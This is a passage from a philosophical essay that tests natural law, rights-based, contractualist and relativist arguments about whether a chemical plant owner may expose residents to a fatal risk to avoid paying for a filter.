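In *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends* (1987), Grisez, Boyle and Finnis suggest asking someone why they are doing something and then repeating the question. Someone who enters a contest to win a prize needs a further reason to want the prize. Eventually the person names something they need no further reason to want, which Grisez, Boyle and Finnis call a basic good. Life, including health and safety, is in the first of their seven categories of basic goods. Money isn't in any of them, because people have reason to want it only for what they can do with it.

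Finnis (1990) argues in *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning* that no scale can rank particular instances of basic goods before we make a moral judgment. If a scale ranked one option above another, nobody would have a reason to choose the lower one, just as nobody has a reason to take $10 instead of $20. But a person deciding whether to read a good book or talk to friends has reasons for both. Finnis adds that these goods are aspects of human persons, who can't be weighed against each other.

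The argument has weaknesses. People often see the appeal of an option they know is worse overall, such as a good job they turn down for a better one. Finnis conceded in notes he later added to the article that he had stated several steps too strongly. Other natural law theorists agree that goods have no common unit but think we can still compare them. People also seem to compare safety with money when they buy a smoke detector but not a sprinkler system.

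Finnis can accept that last point. He thinks people have to compare benefits and burdens by how they feel about them, but he denies that those feelings measure the goods themselves. On this view, the $14 million can accurately reflect those feelings without measuring what a life is worth.

Without a scale for weighing goods against each other, Finnis relies on two tests. One forbids choosing to destroy or damage a basic good in any person, whether as an end or as a means. The owner passes this test because the deaths are neither. Finnis also criticises economists for assuming that buying a right to injure people deliberately is no different in principle from buying a right to skip precautions against the same number of accidents. This distinction helps the owner answer Heinzerling's comparison with a man who shoots someone for profit, but it doesn't show that either right can be bought.

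The other test is fairness, which applies to side effects. Its core is the Golden Rule, that people shouldn't impose burdens on others that they wouldn't want others to impose on them. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez uses fairness to reinterpret the fourth condition of double effect. On his reading, a reason for accepting a bad side effect is proportionate if accepting it breaks no moral principle, including fairness. So a researcher who risks healthy children's lives in a medical experiment lacks a proportionate reason because the risk is unfair, and nobody has to calculate what researchers might learn from it.

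Another of Grisez's examples closely resembles the plant. A gardener protects a crop with a poison that might also harm a neighbour's children. Grisez thinks accepting this risk is probably unfair, since the gardener would object if someone else took such a risk with the gardener's children. To apply the test properly, the plant's owner has to imagine living near somebody else's plant and getting none of the $15 million. Most owners would probably fail the test, because few parents would let a stranger expose their children to a risk of death that the stranger could easily afford to remove.

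But an owner might say, "I'd put up with it. I take a bigger risk every time I drive to the coast." If that's true, the owner isn't breaking the Golden Rule. People have to consult their own feelings to know which burdens are too great, as Finnis says, so the test is easier for a reckless owner to pass than for a nervous one.

Finnis argues that communities judge the fairness of risks through shared decisions rather than private feelings. He says it is fair in his own community to expose others to the risks of driving faster than 10 miles an hour, because custom and law treat those risks as acceptable. He would have no rational criticism of another community that kept to 10 miles an hour and accepted the drawbacks. But he would criticise a driver who does 60 and then, after a crash, argues that the other driver must have been negligent for exceeding 10. Reasoning from facts such as human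 reaction times and the other dangers the community tolerates can inform the limit, but it doesn't determine a single speed.

The residents can use this to ask the owner more searching questions. Does the owner live upwind of the plant? Has the owner ever complained about another factory's emissions? Do other firms in town have to fit filters at a similar cost? An owner who demands protection from risks that other people impose but refuses it to the residents is acting unfairly, even if nobody can say exactly how much risk is too much.

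### Objections to natural law

A common objection to natural law is that facts about what people are like can't prove what they ought to do. This defeats the crudest form of the owner's appeal, which says that humans have always taken risks to prosper and so have a right to. Grisez and colleagues accept that a valid conclusion can't contain anything missing from the premises, but they say that the first principles of natural law aren't deduced from human nature. In their view, a person can see that life is a good worth preserving just by understanding what the words mean. McInerny, in *The Principles of Natural Law*, examines whether Aquinas separated facts from values so strictly. Aquinas does seem to move from what people are naturally inclined towards to what is good for them.

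Calling a principle self-evident won't persuade someone who denies it. But an owner who wears a seat belt already treats life as worth preserving. The owner and the residents disagree about how much the residents' lives should count in the owner's decisions.

Disagreement about what natural law contains is a bigger problem, because reason is supposed to reveal that law to everyone. Aquinas expected people to disagree about its detailed conclusions and blamed passion, bad habits and custom, but each side can blame the other's view on the same causes. Finnis replies that disagreement is only a fact about people and doesn't show that any particular answer is wrong. That's true, but disagreement can still be a reason for doubt. Weiss and the usual defenders of double effect draw opposite conclusions from the same few paragraphs of Aquinas, so an owner who relies on those paragraphs shouldn't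 be too confident.

Locke thought the law of nature was plain to anyone who consulted reason, but that people's interests bias them when they apply it to their own case. Because the law is unwritten, it is also hard to convince people that they have misquoted it unless there is a judge. The owner's $15 million a year depends on one interpretation and the residents' lives depend on another, so neither should have the final say.

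Natural law may also depend on religion. Locke says that people have no right to destroy one another because they are the work and property of one maker. For the same reason, they have no arbitrary power over their own lives and so can't give such a power to a master or a legislature. Without God, people still couldn't give away a power they lack, but Locke would need another reason to believe that they lack it. Grisez says that if his theory ever conflicted with the Church's teaching, he would follow the Church.

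Some of the theory doesn't depend on the theology. Locke also argues that people share the same nature and faculties, so nobody can suppose that others exist for their use. The Golden Rule doesn't need a divine lawgiver either. An owner who keeps the theology has a weaker case, because if residents are God's property, the owner has even less right to risk their lives to save the cost of a filter.

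### Firm bans, but no number

Finnis holds that natural law absolutely forbids intentionally killing or injuring people, enslaving them, and deliberately deceiving them to get a result. An owner who never means to hurt anyone would still break the ban on deception by falsifying the emissions data so that the residents won't ask for a filter, even if the true risk were 1 in 100 million.

There is no equally clear line when the owner is open about the risk and doesn't intend the harm. Suppose the plant's risk to each resident falls to 1 in 10 million a year, while the filter still costs $15 million a year. The filter would then prevent about one death a century, and many residents would feel silly demanding it. Refusing to fit it probably stops being unfair somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, but Aquinas, Locke and Finnis offer no way to find the point. Finnis doesn't consider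 this a defect, because he thinks many such questions have several acceptable answers and a community has to choose one, often by statute. An owner who says natural law permits a risk of 1 in 100,000 has to get that number from somewhere else, and so do residents who say it permits only zero.

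## Testing an appeal to a right against being put at risk

If the residents had a right not to be put at risk at all, they wouldn't need a number from natural law. Every resident would have a claim against the fumes, and the owner would have no liberty to run the plant unfiltered. But residents who drive to work put other people at risk too, so a right that strong would forbid much of what they do themselves.

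### The paralysis problem

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick raised this difficulty in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pictured rights as boundaries around people and their property that others may not cross without permission. *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (Sobel 2012) quotes his remark that in the natural rights tradition even stealing "a penny or a pin" violates someone's rights. If no certain loss is too small to violate a right, it's hard to justify a minimum for losses that are only possible. Driving, flying over a house or lighting a fire would then violate the rights of everyone put at risk, and Nozick admitted that banning all such acts "would ill fit a picture of a free society". Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Anyone who tries to avoid it by allowing small risks has to say how small they must be and justify that limit.

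In *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985), the philosopher Peter Railton used pollution to argue against rights like Locke's. He objected to a morality in which people are "set apart by propertylike boundaries", free to do as they please inside them and absolutely barred from crossing them, because people live in an environment that connects them. Sobel gives an example in which driving, flying, mowing the lawn and making toasters all release a pollutant whose only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. If a person's right to their own body protects them as strongly against the itch as against having a spare kidney taken, much of the world's industry and transport would have to stop. The libertarian Murray Rothbard accepted something close to this in 1970, when he wrote that the remedy was simply to forbid anyone to put pollutants into the air.

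An owner who says that property rights are absolute, so the town can't order a filter, also can't send fumes into the residents' lungs, because the residents own their bodies at least as securely as the owner owns the plant. The residents can't appeal to absolute rights either, unless they are willing to give up their cars, which also put other people at risk.

### Paying people instead of asking them

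Nozick's main answer, on Sobel's reading, was that people may cross each other's boundaries without consent if they pay enough. Sobel calls this "cross and compensate". The payment must leave the other person, by their own standards, no worse off than if nobody had crossed the boundary or paid anything. Nozick applied this to pollution. He thought that if a polluting activity is to continue because its benefits outweigh its costs, those who benefit should actually pay those who bear the costs. This is stricter than the Kaldor-Hicks test, which the plant could pass while the owner kept all $15 million.

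If each resident would accept $140 a year, the owner could pay everyone and still come out $1 million ahead. Nozick worried that paying people their lowest acceptable price gives the whole gain to the person who crosses the boundary. Sobel thinks paying more easily fixes this. In this case, splitting the $1 million evenly between the owner and the residents would raise each resident's payment to $145.

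A worse problem is that the scheme in effect makes other people part-owners of your body. Nozick defined owning something as having the right to decide what happens to it, and the scheme lets others do things to your body for a price you never agreed to. He made the same objection to theories that redistribute wealth.

A resident might also refuse compensation. Sobel imagines someone like Howard Hughes, very rich, terrified of contamination and not interested in the benefits of industry. No affordable sum would leave him as well off as before, so he can veto even a harmless amount of pollution. A town of 100,000 probably has somebody like this, so cross and compensate would lead back to the paralysis it was meant to prevent. An analyst could ignore his preferences and pay him what the risk is objectively worth, but Nozick wanted people to judge their own good.

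The most serious problem for the plant is that nobody can compensate the dead. A billion people might each accept payment for a one in a billion chance of death, as Sobel notes, but probably no amount would satisfy the one who dies in the prime of life. So it matters a great deal whether the owner owes money for the risk or for the harm. Nozick suggested that people might, while alive, sell someone else the right to compensation for their death. A resident could then spend the money, but would still be selling a risk, and would get nothing more if they died.

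### Rights that can give way

McCarthy solves the paralysis problem by giving up the idea that rights are absolute. He defends the Risk Thesis, that people have a right not to have others impose any risk of harm on them, however small the risk. On his view, someone who drives past your house infringes your right but may be doing nothing wrong.

McCarthy borrows from Thomson the idea that, roughly, infringing a right is permissible if the good that comes of it sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. A one in ten chance of a 10-unit harm is as bad as a one in a hundred chance of a 100-unit harm, and both are as bad as a 1-unit harm that is certain to happen. An ordinary drive imposes such a small burden that very little good is needed to justify it. Speeding needs a greater good, such as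 getting a badly injured passenger to hospital, and in normal circumstances nothing justifies exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

McCarthy doesn't say exactly how much good is enough, but he thinks it must be greater than the burden and "probably much greater". The owner's $15 million exceeds the residents' $14 million by only 7%, which is enough for cost-benefit analysis but probably not for McCarthy.

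That result depends on adding the residents' burdens together. If the owner had to outweigh only one resident's burden at a time, $15 million would easily outweigh $140. McCarthy thinks rights add up, though he admits the subject is unclear. He imagines a man who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. The man can dump it in a pond, giving one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, or in a river, giving a million people a risk of one in a million each. If the pond is wrong, McCarthy thinks the river must be wrong too, and the natural explanation is that a million small infringements combine into a stronger objection. The river also causes 100,000 times as many expected deaths, so it would be strange if the man could improve his moral position by choosing it.

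Critics say that the Risk Thesis trivializes rights. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, uses the example of making toast, which slightly raises the chance that a neighbour will die in a fire. If making toast infringes the neighbour's rights and is still permissible, then wanting toast instead of bread can outweigh a right. McCarthy replies that people probably don't take small risks to large numbers of people seriously enough, and that a philosophical theory of rights doesn't have to supply the language of public debate. The reply is reasonable, but it makes "you are infringing my rights" a weaker complaint than the residents probably think, because the owner could answer that they do the same whenever they make toast.

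McCarthy also thinks that people who infringe rights usually owe compensation, and he compares two ways of paying it. Under the Direct Payment Rule, the person who imposes a risk pays everyone who bears it. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, that person pays only those who are harmed, but in full. He prefers the second rule in most cases because it involves far fewer payments and nobody has to work out the probability of harm. For a 1 in 10,000 risk, the first rule requires 10,000 times as many payments.

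His reasons support the opposite conclusion for the plant, because it is easier to list the people who breathe the fumes than to find out whose cancer the fumes caused. Full payment after a death is also impossible. So if the owner owes the residents anything, paying them directly is the more practical rule, and it would cost about $14 million a year.

McCarthy holds that whether an act is permissible depends on the risk it imposes, not on what happens afterwards. He denies that people have a separate right not to be harmed, because if they did, a victim could claim compensation twice. The owner therefore can't dismiss complaints after a lucky year on the grounds that nobody died. A family that has lost someone may find the view harder to accept, because it implies that the owner infringed the same right for everyone in town, including the person who died.

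### Thresholds and taller chimneys

A simpler view might be that people have a right only against high risks. Some libertarians have made exceptions of this kind. Sobel discusses a proposal by Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka, who noticed that full ownership of one's body would forbid putting out a dangerous fire if doing so sent a chip of stone flying a hundred yards to flick somebody's hand. They suggest several possible exceptions, including one for very unlikely harms and one for trivial harms.

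Sobel objects that if a small enough chance of harm infringes no right, the state could hold a lottery in which each person had a tiny chance of losing their organs to someone who needed them. A threshold also lets a tiny increase in risk make a large moral difference. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a plant whose risk rises from just below that level to just above it goes from infringing nobody's rights to infringing everybody's.

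The owner could exploit a threshold of this kind. Suppose people have a right only against risks of death above one in a million a year, and a taller chimney would spread the same fumes over ten million people instead of 100,000. Each person's annual risk would fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, which is below the threshold. The plant would still kill one person a year on average, but the owner could claim that it infringes nobody's rights. The residents near the plant would be safer, but it's hard to believe that building a taller chimney would make the killing morally acceptable.

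A threshold also doesn't explain why two equally small risks can be so different morally.

### The Sunday drive and the revolver

McCarthy compares two acts that give a man called Jones the same chance of dying. In the first, someone drives in the country every Sunday morning just for pleasure, and each drive gives Jones, who lives near the road, a one in a million risk of death. In the second, the same person gets as much pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones, using a gun with a million chambers and one bullet. Nearly everyone thinks the drive is permissible, and many people think the roulette is not. The risk and the benefit are the same in both cases, so multiplying harm by probability can't explain the difference.

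McCarthy suggests that the difference lies in intention, as the doctrine of double effect would imply. The driver only foresees the risk to Jones, while the person playing roulette intends to impose it. On this account, the owner is more like the driver.

Smith gives a good counterexample. A man's toaster is broken, and somebody offers to make him toast if he plays low-risk Russian roulette on his neighbour. He wants only the toast, but if he agrees, he is hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill, and the neighbour would still be justified in using force to stop him. Smith also imagines a man who doesn't want toast and turns on his toaster only because it slightly endangers his neighbour. This is nasty, but most people wouldn't think the neighbour would be justified in breaking his fingers to prevent it.

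Nozick had a different explanation, that driving and mining are valuable to society and a normal part of life, while Russian roulette is neither. Smith doubts that this helps, because making toast wouldn't become as bad as roulette if few people owned toasters, and a town with a cherished tradition of roulette, similar to the lottery in Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*, would still be doing something terrible. So the owner gains little by pointing out that chemical plants are a familiar part of modern life.

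Smith's own solution is to change what "high risk" means. We normally measure risk by probability, but he thinks we also judge it by how much explanation a bad outcome would need. The bullet has to be in some chamber, so no special explanation is needed if it is in the one that kills Jones. But if someone dies because a neighbour made toast, we want to know what went wrong, such as whether the wiring was faulty and why nobody raised the alarm. Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs this kind of explanation, and proposes that people have a right against acts that could harm them without anything very abnormal happening. The roulette infringes that right however many chambers the gun has, but making toast doesn't.

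Smith's proposal also implies that spreading the danger over more people with a taller chimney doesn't remove it. If it would be normal for somebody in a group to die, it must be normal for some particular member to die, because the death has to happen to someone. If all the members are in the same position, they are all at high risk in Smith's sense.

The fumes seem more like the revolver than the toaster. The plant emits them every day when it is working properly, some bodies are more sensitive than others, and the fumes can kill someone without any fault or accident. On Smith's view, then, running the plant unfiltered probably infringes every resident's right.

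Suppose instead that the plant has no emissions but stores ammonia in a tank that will leak only if two valves and an alarm all fail at once, and that this gives each resident the same 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death. A leak would need a lot of explaining, so on Smith's view the tank might not infringe anyone's rights. That is hard to accept, because the residents' chance of dying hasn't changed. In a similar case that Smith discusses, a high fence and penalties for trespassing keep people away from a polluted river. He accepts that dumping chemicals in the river might then infringe no rights, even if there is a more than 60% chance that somebody gets past the fence and is harmed. He argues that the person who dumps them wouldn't be fully responsible, since the harm would be partly due to the trespasser. But the residents near the ammonia tank have done nothing like trespassing, and the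 tank's owner can look up how often valves fail.

Smith's view may also have trouble with ordinary pollution. Car exhaust, like the plant's fumes, can harm people even when nothing has gone wrong. If that is enough to infringe their rights, then nearly every driver infringes somebody's rights, and the paralysis problem returns for the kind of case that Railton used. Smith mentions that his right could be combined with a right against high probabilities of harm. Adding that right would cover a tank that was likely to leak, but it wouldn't solve the problem with exhaust.

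### Could a resident reasonably reject the rule?

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, describes two rules for deciding what is reasonable. An objection has to come from a single person's standpoint, so people can't pool their small complaints into a large one. And it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. So it would be wrong to kill one person to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of them would lose nearly as much as the person killed.

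The owner needs a principle something like "a firm may expose its neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death each year to save the cost of a filter". Contractualists disagree about how strong a resident's objection to this principle is.

On the *ex ante* view, people judge the principle by their prospects before anyone knows who will die. Each resident's complaint has 1/100,000 of the strength of a complaint against certain death. A sole owner who has to spend $15 million a year on a filter probably has a stronger complaint, since a resident might accept the risk for $140. But if a million shareholders owned the plant equally, each would lose only $15 a year, and any resident's complaint would be stronger than any shareholder's. Taken literally, the view makes the residents' protection depend, strangely, on how many people own the plant.

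On the *ex post* view, people judge the principle by its eventual outcomes, even though they don't yet know who will bear them. The plant exposes 100,000 residents to a separate 1-in-100,000 risk of death each year for ten years, so the chance of at least one death is 1 − (99,999/100,000)^1,000,000, or about 99.995%. The complaint of anyone who dies counts in full, and Sophia Reibetanz, whom Endörfer quotes, thinks it should "even if we cannot identify the person in advance". That complaint is far stronger than any owner's complaint about the price of a filter.

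Endörfer suggests that a harm is foreseeable when each of *n* people faces a chance of about 1 in *n*. He also describes this as making at least one case of harm nearly certain. The plant fits the first description exactly in a single year, but the chance of a death that year is only about 63%. Over ten years, the harm is foreseeable on either description. An *ex post* contractualist therefore has to choose which period to judge, as Weiss's reading of Aquinas also required. Scanlon's test gives some reason to choose the longer period, because it applies to general principles and the owner wants permission to keep operating the plant.

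#### The vaccine that every parent would choose

The philosopher Johann Frick has given the best-known argument for the *ex ante* view, which Rüger (2018) sets out and then criticises in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. In Frick's example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves every child with a permanently paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. On the *ex post* view, we should choose the first, because about 1,000 children will die if we choose the second, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. But a parent who thought only of their own child would choose the second. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 out of 10, for example, the second vaccine offers an average of 9.99. Since the same is true of every child, Frick thinks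 we should choose it for all of them, and that we can then tell each parent we did what was best for their child.

This argument is persuasive, but the owner can't use it. Every child who takes the vaccine can expect to benefit overall, whereas the unfiltered plant leaves every resident worse off in expectation, because they bear the risk and the owner gets the money. Endörfer concentrates on cases like the plant, in which one group gets all the benefits and another bears only risk.

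Frick does discount risks in cases where people's interests conflict. In one example, we can either rescue a trapped miner or spend the money on safety improvements that would cut the risk of death for 100 future workers from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue the miner, because no single worker has as much at stake, although we should expect two more workers to die. With 1,000 workers, we should expect 20 more deaths, and the *ex ante* view still favours the rescue. Frick admits that this goes too far and says that contractualists then need another principle, such as a concern about the greater loss of life. The plant raises the same problem. Each resident's *ex ante* complaint is no stronger in a city of ten million than in a town of 100,000, although the plant would kill 100 people a year instead of one.

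#### What the blood test changes

Rüger's main objection is that *ex ante* contractualism changes its verdict when only your knowledge changes. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he fires. One box has thin glass, and if he shoots at it, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, their thick glass will stop the bullets, but flying fragments will disfigure the people inside, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. When you can see that Zeta is in the thin box, contractualists agree that you should save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that any hostage could be in the thin one. Letting the villain shoot at it gives each hostage an expected well-being of about 9.62, compared with 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so *ex ante* contractualists must let one person die to spare 25 people from scars.

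The blood test that identified Ana as the fumes' only possible victim raises the same problem. Before the test, she had the same small complaint as everybody else in town. Afterwards, she faces certain death and her complaint is decisive. The fumes would have killed her either way, but an owner who wanted to keep the plant running would have a reason not to test anybody. Frick can partly answer this, because he thinks leaving a victim unidentified is acceptable only if finding out more would exceed justifiable limits on spending. An owner who refused a cheap test wouldn't meet that condition, but if no test existed, Ana's complaint would still be tiny.

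*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers a solution that discounts complaints by the objective risk rather than by the risk judged from what people know. If Ana's body already made her death certain, her complaint would have full strength even before anyone tested her blood. Rüger doubts that such objective probabilities exist at the physical level, and an owner who didn't know them couldn't use them to decide what to do.

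#### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

The *ex post* view is also hard to accept, because taken strictly it would prohibit air travel. Falling aircraft parts will sooner or later injure somebody on the ground, and that person's complaint is stronger than any traveller's complaint about losing the chance to fly. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford pointed out that the view would rule out many other ordinary activities, which is the paralysis problem again. Scanlon first held the *ex post* view but later gave it up, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

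Endörfer thinks compensation can rescue the *ex post* view. In his example, an Amish farmer called Jeb, who never flies, loses an arm to falling debris. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one in a million chance of an injury like Jeb's. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. An airline could promise that sum to anyone it injures, or it could pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents and owe nothing more. Before the accident, the two offers have the same expected value. If the airline raised its payment to a dollar, anyone who cared only about expected value would take the dollar. An *ex ante* contractualist then has to say that the airline owes Jeb nothing more, which Endörfer calls callous. On the *ex post* view, people may fly as long as the airline pays Jeb the $500,000.

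Defenders of the *ex ante* view could reply that everyone has a duty to help an injured man. Endörfer argues that if this duty requires no more than a ride to hospital, the view is still callous. If it requires help worth $500,000, the *ex post* view would allow air travel too, and the *ex ante* view loses its main advantage.

For the plant, the two offers would be $140 a year to every resident or $14 million to the family of each victim. Jeb can buy a prosthetic arm and live comfortably, but the plant's victims will be dead, so paying their families doesn't answer the victims' complaint. The *ex post* view therefore allows air travel with compensation in a case like Jeb's, but rules out the unfiltered plant. The answer might be different if the region's drinking water depended on running the plant unfiltered, because someone who died from dirty water would have as strong a complaint as someone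 who died from the fumes.

Some philosophers want to combine the two views. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. The surviving residents would then also have a complaint, though a much weaker one than the victim's.

### Whether it all comes back to adding up

The legal scholar Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, doubts that any of these theories offers a workable alternative to cost-benefit analysis. She argues that when people who object to adding up gains and losses across different individuals have to say which risky acts are permissible, they either give no answer or end up adding after all.

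Fried thinks part of the trouble is that philosophers treat imposing a risk and causing a harm as two kinds of conduct, when they are the same conduct seen before and after the result. Thomson wrote that if she played Russian roulette on you without your knowledge and the gun didn't fire, it wasn't obvious that she had infringed any right of yours. Fried replies that a theory can't guide action if it can be applied only after the act is over. She also complains that philosophers test their principles on rescues with identified victims and certain outcomes. Few regulators face such cases, and she thinks people's confident intuitions tend to disappear when the victims are unknown and the harm is only probable.

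Her charge fits McCarthy fairly well. If the residents' rights add up, his method compares $15 million with $14 million as an economist would, but requires a bigger margin. Fried counts even weighted sums as aggregation, unless the weights are so large that they work as absolute limits. Contractualists start out without adding up complaints, but tend to add them up once the numbers get large. Frick considers the total loss of life when there are 1,000 miners. Rüger points out that *ex post* contractualists could do something similar in the vaccine case, by saying that saving 1,000 lives doesn't justify a million paralysed legs. He is unhappy with such exceptions, because a theory contributes little if its defenders turn to another principle whenever it gives the wrong answer.

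Still, theories that all add up costs and benefits across people at some point can disagree about the plant. If a life is valued at $14 million, ordinary cost-benefit analysis allows the owner to leave out the filter. McCarthy's method probably doesn't, and the *ex post* view certainly doesn't. Fried may be right that nobody can regulate a whole economy without some adding up of this kind, but her argument doesn't show what the owner needs to show, that a bare surplus of benefits over costs is enough to justify a death.

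Fried also insists that whether to allow an act and who should pay for the harm it does are separate questions, though several of these theories run them together. She treats each level of precaution as a different act, so driving at 50 miles an hour is one act and driving at 65 is another. By the same reasoning, running the plant with a filter and running it without one are different acts, and the owner has to defend the second. Setting up a generous fund for victims' families settles who will pay, but not whether the owner should be allowed to run the plant without a filter. Nozick and Endörfer think payment can sometimes help make an act permissible, but neither has a way to pay the person who dies.

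## Testing an appeal to what most people believe

An owner who gets little help from theories of rights may give up on philosophers and appeal to what most people believe. The owner might say that philosophers can't agree with each other, while ordinary people drive, fly and live beside factories without feeling wronged. The owner can also cite the survey in which 70% of residents call the plant's risk acceptable. Their belief could be what makes the risk acceptable, or only evidence that it is. The owner can't easily claim both, because belief is good evidence only if the majority judges well, whereas if belief makes the risk acceptable, the majority is right however badly it judges.

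### Belief as what makes a risk acceptable

The crudest theory of this kind is simple subjectivism, which holds that people who call an act right are only reporting that they approve of it. An owner who sincerely calls the plant acceptable and a resident who sincerely calls it unacceptable are then both telling the truth, and they aren't disagreeing, any more than if one had said "I'm hungry" and the other "I'm not". Some subjectivists say instead that an act is right if the speaker would approve of it after learning the facts and thinking calmly. This version allows people to make moral mistakes, but it makes the survey much less useful, because residents' current views may differ from the ones they would hold under those conditions.

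The owner needs a form of relativism to make a majority's opinion decisive. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman distinguishes three forms. Normative moral relativism holds that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands. Moral judgment relativism holds that someone who calls an act wrong is implicitly referring to a speaker, a group or a set of standards, much as someone who says it's noon is referring to a time zone. Meta-ethical relativism concerns what makes moral judgments true or justified, and holds that two conflicting judgments about the same act can both be correct.

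None of these views gives the majority any special standing, so the owner has to assume further that the standards that count are the ones most people in a society currently hold.

#### The reformer who is wrong by definition

On that version of relativism, the first resident to object to the fumes is mistaken, however good her objection. Once 50,001 of the 100,000 residents agree with her, she becomes right, though the fumes have not changed. Cancer statistics affect whether she is right only by winning people over. This is a strange account of her objection, because she thinks the town has overlooked something and would think so even if nobody ever joined her. The theory also implies that early opponents of slavery were wrong wherever most people approved of slavery.

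Relativists can reply that a society's standards go deeper than its current opinions. Perhaps the town believes that nobody should endanger a child to save money, and hasn't noticed that the plant does this. The reformer is then right by the town's own standards, and most residents are wrong about what those standards imply. This is a good reply, but an owner who accepts it can no longer rely on the survey, because 70% of residents could be mistaken about whether the town's deeper standards permit the plant.

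A relativist could also accept that the reformer is wrong today and will be right tomorrow, and compare moral change to a change of language. Nobody thinks the first people to use a new word had discovered its true meaning. But a town that stopped thinking of the plant's victims as acceptable losses would feel that it had corrected an error. It might apologise to the families, which would make little sense if the deaths had been acceptable at the time.

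#### Whose majority counts

The owner also has to decide whose opinions to count. Suppose 70% of the town accepts the risk, 80% of those who live within a mile of the chimney reject it, and most people in the country think no firm should save money this way. The plant is acceptable by the town's standards and unacceptable by the other two. The owner will want to use the town's standards, but needs a reason. The principle "the people most affected should decide" would support choosing the neighbourhood, and "everyone under the same laws should decide" would support choosing the country. Both are moral principles, so the owner has to say what makes them true. If the answer is that a majority believes them, the owner again has to say which majority counts.

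A common example used to defend relativism has a similar problem. The philosopher Mary Midgley discussed a custom in medieval Japan by which a samurai tried out a new sword on a passing stranger. Saying that this was acceptable in that society, though it wouldn't be in ours, assumes that the society agreed about it. But the passing strangers belonged to the society too, and nobody knows how many of them approved.

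Under relativism, if most of the town believes in forcing the owner to fit a filter, the town is right to do it. This is true even though some people like relativism because it seems tolerant, and the owner may hope that a tolerant town would leave the plant alone.

#### How relativists answer

In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Harman argued that morality arises when people reach an implicit agreement about how to treat one another, so his own relativism doesn't depend on opinion polls. He thought this explained why most people consider harming someone much worse than failing to help. On his account, everyone gains from a rule against harming each other, but the rich and strong would lose from a strong duty to help, so people settled on a strict rule against harm and a weak duty to give aid. By doing harm, the owner breaks the rule that the residents had most reason to insist on.

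If what is moral depends on bargaining, as Harman's theory holds, a company that dominated a town might have bargained for permission to pollute it. The theory can explain how the residents came to accept those terms, but they would need a standard outside the bargain to call the terms unfair.

Harman also imagined a man brought up by a gang of professional killers, who is about to murder a bank manager and sees no reason not to. Harman thought it would be odd to say that this man morally ought not to do it, because anyone who says so assumes that he shares the considerations that move the rest of us. But we could still regard him as an enemy and stop him. An owner who cared nothing for the residents might escape blame in the same way, but would not gain a right to be left alone.

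*What Is Harman Style Relativism* questions whether Harman's relativism is clear enough to judge, because he doesn't explain in enough detail how to assign truth conditions to moral judgments. Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether an ordinary speaker who calls something wrong agrees with him. The owner has the same difficulty, since "most people think the risk is acceptable" is useful only if those people all mean the same thing by "acceptable".

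David Wong, another relativist, argues in *Natural Moralities* (2006) that there is more than one true morality, but that a group can't make a set of rules true just by accepting it. He thinks moralities exist to help people cooperate and live worthwhile lives, and that, given human nature, some rules do this badly. He also thinks a morality must be justifiable, without falsehoods, to the people whose interests it subordinates. If the 70% accept the plant because the owner told them the fumes were harmless, their acceptance can't justify it on Wong's view. Even if they know the risk, the owner still has to justify it to the people who bear it.

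So the relativist theories that are easiest to defend don't support the owner's appeal to majority belief. The version that would make the survey decisive also implies that every lone objector is wrong, and it gives no way to decide whose survey to use.

### The agreement of mankind

The owner may have a stronger argument if they treat the 70% as evidence. Cicero argued this way in the *Tusculan Disputations*, where he wrote that we should regard the agreement of all peoples on any matter as a law of nature, and used this to argue that the gods exist. In 1625, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius explained why agreement might be evidence. An effect found everywhere probably has a cause that operates everywhere, so if people in many times and places hold the same moral belief, the cause may be that they all reached it through reason.

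John Locke rejected the argument in the fifth of his *Essays on the Law of Nature*, which he wrote in Latin in the early 1660s and never published. He concluded that people couldn't learn the law of nature from the general consent of mankind.

Locke first set aside agreements that people make for their own convenience, such as the practice of letting ambassadors travel safely. Such an agreement may be nearly universal, but it only shows that countries find it useful. An owner who points out that every industrial country licenses chemical plants is citing a similar practice.

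Locke then argued that if the conduct of the majority showed what was right, we could justify almost any wickedness by example. He thought people's opinions were no better a guide, because historians and travellers had described whole peoples who approved of theft and other things that he thought plainly wrong. He concluded that the universal agreement Cicero relied on didn't exist.

Locke's last argument applies even if everyone does agree on a moral rule. He said their agreement might make him believe the rule more readily, but he wouldn't know it to be a law of nature unless he worked it out from principles himself. Otherwise he would only be trusting other people, who might be trusting each other.

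The owner can accept nearly all of this. Locke wanted knowledge, whereas a regulator deciding about a filter has to rely on what is likely. Locke also admitted that agreement might make a belief more credible. How much more depends on how good each person's judgment is and whether people judge independently. About a century after Locke, a French mathematician worked out how to calculate this.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

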